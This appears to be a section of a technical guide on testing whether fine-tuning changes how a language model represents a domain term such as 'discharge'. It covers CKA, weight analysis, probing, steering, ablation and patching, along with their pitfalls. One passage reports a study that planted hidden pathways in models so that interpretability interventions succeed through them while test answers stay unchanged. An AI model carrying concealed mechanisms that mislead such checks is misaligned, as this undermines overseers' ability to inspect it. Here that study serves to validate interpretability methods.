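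### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. We first subtract the average hidden state from each model's set. We then make a table K for the base model, where Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the hidden states for sentences i and j, and a table L for the fine-tuned model in the same way. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

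CKA equals 1 if the two models arrange the sentences in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall size. If hidden states had only one coordinate, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two models' values for that coordinate. Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change CKA, so it does not measure the shared offset.

CKA is useful for finding layers where fine-tuning rearranged the hidden states, but it's a poor way to detect a change in one term. The directions with the most variance dominate it. Suppose topic accounts for a variance of 9 along one direction, and the sense of "discharge" accounts for a variance of 1 along another. If fine-tuning erased the distinction between the senses completely and changed nothing else, CKA would be

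9/√(9² + 1²) = 0.994

A report of 99% similarity could therefore hide the loss of exactly the distinction we wanted to measure.

The standard estimate also depends on the number of sentences. If hidden states vary equally in p dimensions and the true value is t, then n sentences give an estimate of roughly

t + (1 − t) × p/(n + p)

With 4,096 dimensions and 200 sentences, two completely unrelated sets of hidden states would appear to have a CKA of 0.95. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so the bias is smaller, but it can still be large enough to reverse a comparison. If they vary mostly along p = 100 dimensions, a rank-4 adapter with a true CKA of 0.90, measured on 2,000 sentences, gets an estimate of 0.905. A rank-32 adapter with a true CKA of 0.80, measured on 50 sentences, gets 0.933. The estimates wrongly suggest that the rank-32 adapter changed the model less.

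Kutlusan and Li used a version of CKA that corrects for this bias. They also had to correct a mismatched comparison of representations before they could tell which of their conclusions held up. Their work on adapter rank shows that training length also affects comparisons. On one set of breast ultrasound images, a rank-16 adapter scored 0.030 higher than a rank-4 adapter after 20 passes through the training data. After 40 passes the difference was 0.001, so most of the apparent effect of rank came from stopping early. The control fine-tune therefore needs the same settings as the hospital model, including the number of training steps.

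### New directions or existing ones

If the gap at "discharge" does change, fine-tuning may have strengthened a direction the base model already used. It may instead have created a new direction, which measuring along the base model's concept direction could miss.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) summarises two early studies of the encoder BERT, by Merchant and colleagues (2020) and by Zhou and Srikumar (2022). In both, fine-tuning preserved the model's core linguistic features and added features related to the new task. The BERT models were much smaller than current language models and were usually fine-tuned to classify text.

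The most relevant evidence on domain terms comes from *From Behavior to Geometry*, a study of LoRA and word senses. Wang, He and Ling (2026) found that LoRA creates new directions that separate a word's senses, rather than reshaping existing ones. These directions appear in the middle layers, at the token positions that matter most for the task. They argue that this explains why LoRA models do well on text like their training data but transfer poorly to other domains.

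They then designed a LoRA configuration that put more of the adapter's capacity in those layers. It improved results inside and outside the training domain without a larger training budget. This suggests the middle layers matter, but the configuration also promoted more varied ranks and adjusted the answer tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of layers alone.

The result may not carry over to the hospital model because the two training tasks differ. A word-sense task requires the model to output the right sense, so training directly rewards making that sense readable. The hospital's model was trained only to predict the next token of a clinical note, which often doesn't require distinguishing the discharge of a patient from the discharge of a capacitor. The study is still a good reason to refit the direction in the fine-tuned model's middle layers and to test it on notes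 from another hospital.

Tanwar and colleagues reach a different conclusion about where new directions appear, but they measured weights. They compared publicly released medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 with the models they came from, and they don't say whether the developers used LoRA. The weights before and after fine-tuning had cosine similarities of at least 0.9975. The pattern of active MLP neurons on medical articles also changed little, which they take to mean that fine-tuning altered only a small part of the representation.

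That measure of neuron activity could understate the change. It counts the edits needed to turn one model's list of active and inactive neurons into the other's, and an edit can insert or delete an entry. The lists 1010 and 0101 differ at every neuron but are only two edits apart, because deleting the first entry of 1010 and adding a 1 at the end gives 0101.

To look for new directions, Tanwar and colleagues took the strongest output directions of each base matrix, enough to cover 99.75% of its squared singular values. They then calculated how much of the weight change T lay within them:

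share = ‖UUᵀT‖² / ‖T‖²

where the columns of U are those directions. (Their formula omits the squares, but the scores they report match the squared version.) A share near 1 means that fine-tuning reused existing output directions, and a share near 0 means that it added new ones. The shares were high for the attention matrices and low for the gate and up matrices of the MLP. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing directions in attention and writes new ones in the MLP.

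However, the shapes of the matrices alone could produce this pattern. For example, a matrix that turns two numbers into three can only produce outputs in a plane, and a random update to it would have on average two-thirds of its squared size in that plane. The gate and up matrices of Llama-3-8B turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so a random update would have on average at most 4,096/14,336 = 0.286 of its squared size in the space of possible outputs. In Qwen2.5-7B the limit is 3,584/18,944 = 0.189.

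| Fine-tuned model | Gate | Up | Highest share expected by chance for gate and up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, medicine | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5, medicine | 0.195 | 0.211 | 0.189 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 0.460 | 0.443 | 0.189 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5, maths | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.189 | 0.995 |

In the gate and up matrices, the medical models reused existing directions almost exactly as much as random updates would. The code and maths models reused them more than chance would predict. The down matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, so the base matrix can already write in nearly every direction, and almost any update counts as reuse.

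The attention matrices follow the same rule. In these models, the key and value matrices also have fewer outputs than inputs, and their shares are between 0.91 and 0.99. The query and output matrices are square, with shares between 0.75 and 0.91. Fine-tuning may still affect attention and the MLP differently, but showing this would require comparing these scores with those of random updates of the same shape. Counting intruder dimensions, as described in an earlier section, is another way to look for new singular vectors.

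Another of their experiments is weaker than it looks. They subtracted the weight change from the medical Llama model, and its average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72% to 25%. But the weight change is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, so subtracting it should give back the base model, for which they report 69% in another comparison. Much of the fall therefore probably comes from how they prompted the model.

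The two studies don't contradict each other. Outputs of the gate and up matrices are not hidden states, so a new direction in those outputs needn't appear in the hidden state at "discharge". Conversely, existing weights responding to a changed input could produce a new direction in the hidden states.

### What happens to the terms of a field

Researchers can also measure how fine-tuning changes the probability a model gives a term when generating text. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 medical exam questions and labelled them by specialty. They fine-tuned eight models and tested them on six specialties. They compiled a list of clinical terms for each specialty and compared the probabilities the models gave these terms before and after fine-tuning.

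The probabilities rose for every specialty, whichever one a model had trained on. Training on neurology questions even gave the best results on cardiology questions. Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the improvement comes from a general shift towards medicine, and that the models learned relatively little about their own specialty.

Each specialty's model serves as a control for the others. Suppose the log-probability of "arrhythmia" rose by 0.50 after training on cardiology and by 0.45 after training on neurology. Someone with only the cardiology model might credit the whole 0.50 to cardiology training, when training on neurology questions would have produced most of the same increase. Some overlap between the specialties is likely, since a question about a stroke may involve both the heart and the brain, and this overlap could explain part of the neurology model's increase. Like the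 token scores in the previous section, output probabilities can't show how the hidden state at a term changed.

In the hospital example, a control trained on notes from a different department would test whether the change is specific to one department. If the representation of "discharge" changes equally after training on notes from surgery and from psychiatry, the change probably comes from clinical writing in general.

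Ordinary fine-tuning may do little for a rare term because so few training positions contain it. In *TermGPT*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that specialised terms made up only 0.08% of a Chinese legal dataset. In their example of the damage a confusion can do, a model reviewing a loan interprets "supervisor" as an executive supervisor, does not detect that nobody informed the supervisory board, and approves the loan.

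Their method trains the model on terms that are easy to confuse. After an initial round of training on questions and answers, it compares the vector of a question q with the vectors of one correct answer a and three wrong ones. The loss is

−log [exp(q·a/τ) / Σ exp(q·x/τ)]

where the sum runs over all four answers x and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With τ = 0.1, a dot product of 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.7 for each wrong one makes the fraction inside the logarithm 0.48. Lowering the wrong ones to 0.4 raises it to 0.95. A final stage replaces the correct term in a sentence with a similar wrong one and lowers the probability of the wrong term's tokens.

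Sun and colleagues tested the method on this legal dataset and on 3,647 terms from Chinese financial regulations. It beat the other methods by an average of 6.14% on open questions and 2.60% on multiple-choice questions. The model chose the right term more often, but these scores don't measure how its hidden states changed. The motivation for the method is also debatable. Sun and colleagues argue that language models spread their token embeddings too evenly, while Ethayarajh found hidden states crowded into a narrow range of directions. These claims concern different vectors, and how evenly the vectors are spread can vary between models, so it is worth measuring the spread before choosing a training method to correct it.

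The studies measured quite different things, and only two of them clearly used LoRA.

| Study | What it measured | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews | Similarity between the names of heart conditions | Yes |
| Wang, He and Ling | Directions that separate word senses | Yes |
| Tanwar and colleagues | Weights, and neuron activity on medical articles | Not stated |
| Yan and colleagues | Output probabilities of clinical terms | Unclear |
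| Sun and colleagues | Answers to questions about legal and financial terms | Unclear |

We can also measure how fine-tuning changes the gap between easily confused terms. The base model could already distinguish a patient's discharge from a capacitor's, which is the difference the hospital-sense direction captures. The clinical notes may have taught the model a finer distinction, such as the one between a discharge and a transfer to another ward. To test this, we can fit a direction in the base model that separates "discharge" from "transfer" in otherwise identical hospital sentences, and compare the gap along it before and after fine-tuning. If the gap grows from 1.2 to 2.0 while the gap between "process" and "delay" in the same sentences stays constant, the model has probably changed its representation of "discharge", "transfer" or both. The gap between the hospital and electrical senses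 of "discharge" could stay at 3.0 throughout.

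## Testing whether the model uses what was read

Later layers may not use information that researchers can read from a hidden state with a probe, lens or verbalizer. Suppose the gap between the senses of "discharge" had grown after fine-tuning, but not in the control fine-tune. The hospital model might still write exactly what it would have written without that growth. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

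### Why decodable information may go unused

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the first separates the hospital sense from the electrical one. If every later matrix multiplies that coordinate by zero, a probe can still identify the sense perfectly, but the sense has no effect on the output.

Unused information can arise in several ways. Attention may copy "patient" to the position of "discharge" because it helps with some other prediction, which also makes the sense of "discharge" decodable. Or an earlier layer may have already used the sense, and traces of it can remain because each layer adds to the residual stream and seldom erases what is there.

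In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how well being able to decode a property from a model's hidden states predicts that the model uses it. They removed one linguistic property at a time from BERT's last-layer hidden states and studied the effect on word prediction. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats with a new probe until the probe does no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

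BERT's word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
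| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing the most common label. Yet removing the boundary information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with how much removing a property harmed word prediction, although six properties are too few to detect any but a strong correlation.

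The random control matters most for grammatical relations. That test deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, which leaves very little information of any kind. Deleting the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage.

In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing grammatical relations reduced it to 4.7%, as did removing random directions, so by their own criterion this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries therefore applies mainly to visible words, and only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used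 the boundaries.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction v, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state:

h → h + αv

If adding the hospital-sense direction to a hidden state makes hospital words more likely further on in the text, some later layer responds to that direction. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes, because adding it can produce hidden states that ordinary text never does. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the direction may have been added with too little strength or at too late a layer.

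The gap between the two senses' average projections is a natural unit for α. In the hospital model, the averages are 3.1 for hospital sentences and 0.1 for electrical ones, so α = 3 moves an average electrical sentence to the hospital average. Testing α at −3, −1.5, 1.5, 3 and 6 shows whether the effect grows steadily and reverses with the sign. An effect that appears only at α = 30 is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

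Random vectors of the same length show how much any disturbance of that size would change the output, but they are a weak control because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions that later layers are sensitive to. A stricter control is a difference of means calculated after shuffling the labels, or a direction for an unrelated distinction such as past and present tense, with either one rescaled to the same length.

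Steering should also leave unrelated tasks alone. If it makes the model mention patients in a recipe, the direction probably represents medicine in general.

### Ablation

Ablation removes the component of the hidden state along v:

h → h − (h·v)v

If ablating a component changes the output more than the controls do, the output depended on that component. Ablation is therefore better evidence of use than steering, which only shows what the model can respond to.

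The formula sets the projection to zero, which need not be a neutral value. In the hospital model, zero lies slightly below the electrical average of 0.1. Ablating v would make every "discharge" look electrical, and hospital continuations could become less likely for that reason alone. Replacing the projection with the midpoint between the senses, m = 1.6, avoids this:

h → h − (h·v − m)v

Deleting the direction changes the hidden state of an average hospital sentence by 1.5. Adding a random vector of length 1.5 is a fairer control than deleting a random direction, which might change the hidden state much less.

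If an ablation has no effect, the model may still encode the sense along another direction or at another position, such as "patient". Later layers can also compensate for what the ablation removed. A new probe fitted to the ablated hidden states can show whether information remains at the same position. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes mean projection and LEACE for erasing a property more cleanly.

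The choice of task also affects what the test can detect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the hidden states that the Jacobian lens captures. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, so a test of fluency alone would not have detected the damage.

### Patching

Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Let h(A) come from a hospital sentence and h(B) from an electrical one. The researcher runs the model on the electrical sentence and replaces either the whole state or only its component along v:

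whole state: h(B) → h(A)

one component: h(B) → h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B))v

If the output shifts towards that of the hospital sentence, the patched part carried a difference that later layers can use. Patching the whole state can't show which property caused the shift, since the two states may also differ in topic or grammar.

The two runs can also come from different models. To test a fine-tuned model, the researcher runs the base model on a sentence, replaces its hidden state at "discharge" after layer 20 with the fine-tuned model's state for the same sentence, and then runs the base model's remaining layers, 21 to 32. Any change in the output comes from the new hidden state, because the later weights are the same. The reverse patch puts the base model's state into the fine-tuned model and shows how much of the new behaviour depends on the change in the hidden state. Minder and colleagues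 used a reverse patch restricted to one direction when they replaced the component along the average activation difference, as described earlier.

A negative result in the base model may mean either that the change doesn't matter or that fine-tuning trained the later layers to use a direction that the base model's layers don't use. In the second case, the reverse patch should still weaken the new behaviour.

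Patching every position after layer 20 is equivalent to running the fine-tuned model with the adapters in layers 21 to 32 switched off. The two should give the same output up to rounding, so comparing them is a useful check on the code.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching one component can succeed even when the model doesn't use the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. The network maps an input x to the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

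Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third coordinate unchanged. The projections of (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) onto v differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The new hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v carried x. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected first coordinate to change the dormant second coordinate, which affects the output.

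Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that patching along it would change the output as intended. They searched inside an MLP, just before its down matrix, and in the hidden state after the same layer.

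The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and at 100% it has disappeared on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part, which the down matrix maps to zero. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the hidden state, all three patches worked. (There, the disconnected part is what three attention heads important for this task ignore.)

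They also show that for a one-direction patch inside an MLP, there is a rank-1 change to the MLP's down matrix that has the same effect at that token. A rank-1 LoRA adapter is also a rank-1 change to a weight matrix. So if a model learns something new through such an adapter, the adapter's location doesn't show where the base model stored related knowledge.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They take the third coordinate of the tiny network, which plainly carries x, and apply the test of removing the disconnected part. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a faithful direction fails the test.

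That calculation leaves the remainder shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the remainder gives 5. The remainder of the illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, with or without rescaling, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

The objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters because several components often contribute to one answer. A second experiment, on factual knowledge, trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues expect those directions to be overfitted.

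The two groups also disagree about what counts as an explanation. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel out, and patching one would then reveal a real structure. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because random weights also produced such directions. Both groups found a direction in the hidden state that changed the answer in at least 70% of cases. This favours testing a domain term in the hidden states rather than inside an MLP.

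### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Hidden states don't remove the problem if training chose the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every one-direction patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states and g the gradient of the output score. For small changes, the effects are

whole state: g·Δ

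direction d of length 1: (g·d)(d·Δ)

If g = (1, 0) and Δ = (3, 4), the whole state has an effect of 3. The direction (2, 1)/√5 has an effect of 4, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state when the effect of the rest has the opposite sign. A training method that rewards large effects will tend to find such a direction, even if that direction doesn't isolate the concept better.

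In six small models, patching a trained direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, a verb in a film review, patching the whole state produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, and patching the trained direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect, most of the difference disappeared.

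The effects of difference-of-means directions stayed close to that of the whole state without any such correction because, by the formula, a direction parallel to Δ has exactly the effect g·Δ. A hospital-sense direction fitted as a difference of means is therefore less prone to this problem than one trained to change the output. If its effect still exceeds that of the whole state, the excess is not evidence that the direction captures the sense particularly well.

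Interventions can also activate "hidden pathways", parts of a model that stay inactive on natural hidden states but affect behaviour under an intervention (Grant and colleagues, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models without changing their answers to the test prompts. They trained new directions on these models in a task on choosing "he" or "she". When the pathways were visible in the activity of individual units, 81–100% of the directions' successes came mainly through the pathways.

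Patching strength also mattered. Liu and Chen tested directions trained on the original models at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. In the two Pythia models, 39–63% of these directions' successes on the same task still came mainly through the visible pathways.

Results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where the answer depended on later units being active outside their normal range in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. But the same check detected only 0–2.6% of the successes that came through planted pathways whose units all stayed within their normal ranges, so it can't rule out pathways of that kind.

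According to *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far an intervention moves hidden states away from natural ones, and to test the intervention in different contexts. But distance alone is a poor warning sign, because Liu and Chen found that on the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural hidden states than genuine successes did.

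### Persona vectors

The tests so far intervene on one or two models. Another approach is to measure how a model moves along a persona vector during fine-tuning and compare that with changes in its behaviour. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, chosen before the fine-tuning under study. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that movement along such a vector predicted a change in the trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* notes that they also studied how to use these representations to control traits during fine-tuning.

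Choosing the direction in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever one fits the result. The correlation still doesn't show that the movement caused the new behaviour, since the same training data could change both through separate weights. Researchers can test for a causal role by blocking movement along the chosen direction. If this prevents the new behaviour, and blocking movement along other directions doesn't, the movement probably contributed to it.

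Such comparisons assume that the vector keeps its meaning as the model changes. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 still steered the same traits in the finished chat model. This supports using a base model's vector on a fine-tuned model, though steering shows only that later layers still respond to the vector.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in its lens readouts. Ablating these new representations largely reversed the improvement, which is much stronger evidence that the model used them than the readouts alone.

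The hospital could adapt the persona-vector design by training five adapters, each on notes that keep a different share (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) of the sentences containing "discharge", and replacing the removed sentences with other clinical sentences. If the gap between the senses of "discharge" widens and the model's choice of words shifts as that share rises, the gap becomes a good candidate for ablation.

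### Applying the tests to "discharge"

The test prompt is a neutral introduction followed by "The discharge took hours because the". The output measure is the next-word score of "patient" minus that of "battery". The interventions change the hidden state at "discharge" after layer 20. Since the prediction comes several tokens later, any effect has to pass through attention, so a direction can't change this difference just by raising a word's score at "discharge".

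Suppose the measure is 0.2 in the base model and 2.6 in the hospital model. Patching the hospital model's state at "discharge" into the base model raises the measure to 0.9. Patching all positions raises it to 1.5, so the adapters in layers 21 to 32 account for the remaining 1.1.

Suppose the same patch at "process", in "The process took hours because the", raises the measure by 0.6. Then only 0.1 of the 0.7 rise at "discharge" is specific to that word, so the rise is weak evidence that the word has gained a new meaning. This fits the earlier finding that the shift of "discharge" along the hospital-sense direction was no larger than that of ordinary words.

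The conclusions would change if the results were different. In the next table, steering and patching use the same ambiguous sentence. Ablation uses "The nurse explained that the discharge took hours because the", where "nurse" is a clue to the meaning of "discharge".

| Test | Change in the measure | Control result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the hospital model, α = 3 | +1.8 | Random directions: −0.1 to +0.1; "process": +0.2 | Later layers respond to the direction, mostly at this word |
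| Steering the hospital model, α = 3 | +1.8 | "Process": +1.7 | The direction acts as a general medical topic |
| Steering the hospital model, α = 3 | 0.0 | At α = 30, random directions also disrupt the text | No evidence of use |
| Ablation in the hospital model | −1.2 | Random changes of equal length: −0.1 | The output depended on this component |
| Ablation in the hospital model | 0.0 | Steering: +1.8 | The model can use the direction, but didn't need it here or had the information elsewhere |
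| Patch into the base model | +0.7 | "Process": +0.1 | Fine-tuning changed the word's hidden state in a way the base model can use |
| Patch into the base model | 0.0 | Reverse patch: −0.9 | The hospital model's later layers use a change that the base model's layers ignore |

The same patches should also be run with hidden states from the control model, which was fine-tuned on notes without the word "discharge". If its hidden state at "discharge" also raises the base model's measure by 0.7, the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning on sentences that contain the word.

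### A checklist for judging a claim

A claim that fine-tuning gave a domain term a new representation that the model uses has to meet five requirements, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the next. For example, the base and fine-tuned models may both use the same distinction between the term's senses, so an ablation can succeed even though fine-tuning didn't change that distinction.

| Requirement | Evidence needed |
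|---|---|
| Decodable on held-out data | The direction separates the senses in documents that played no part in fitting it or choosing the layer |
| Above chance baselines | The result beats word counts, random labels and the best score that the same number of random attempts would give |
| Specific to the term | The change is larger than at similar ordinary words in the same contexts |
| Changed relative to a control fine-tune | The change is larger than in a matched fine-tune without the term, and larger than the variation between training runs |
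| Used by the model | Ablating or patching the changed component alters the output more than equally large control changes do, without relying on an effect beyond that of the whole state |
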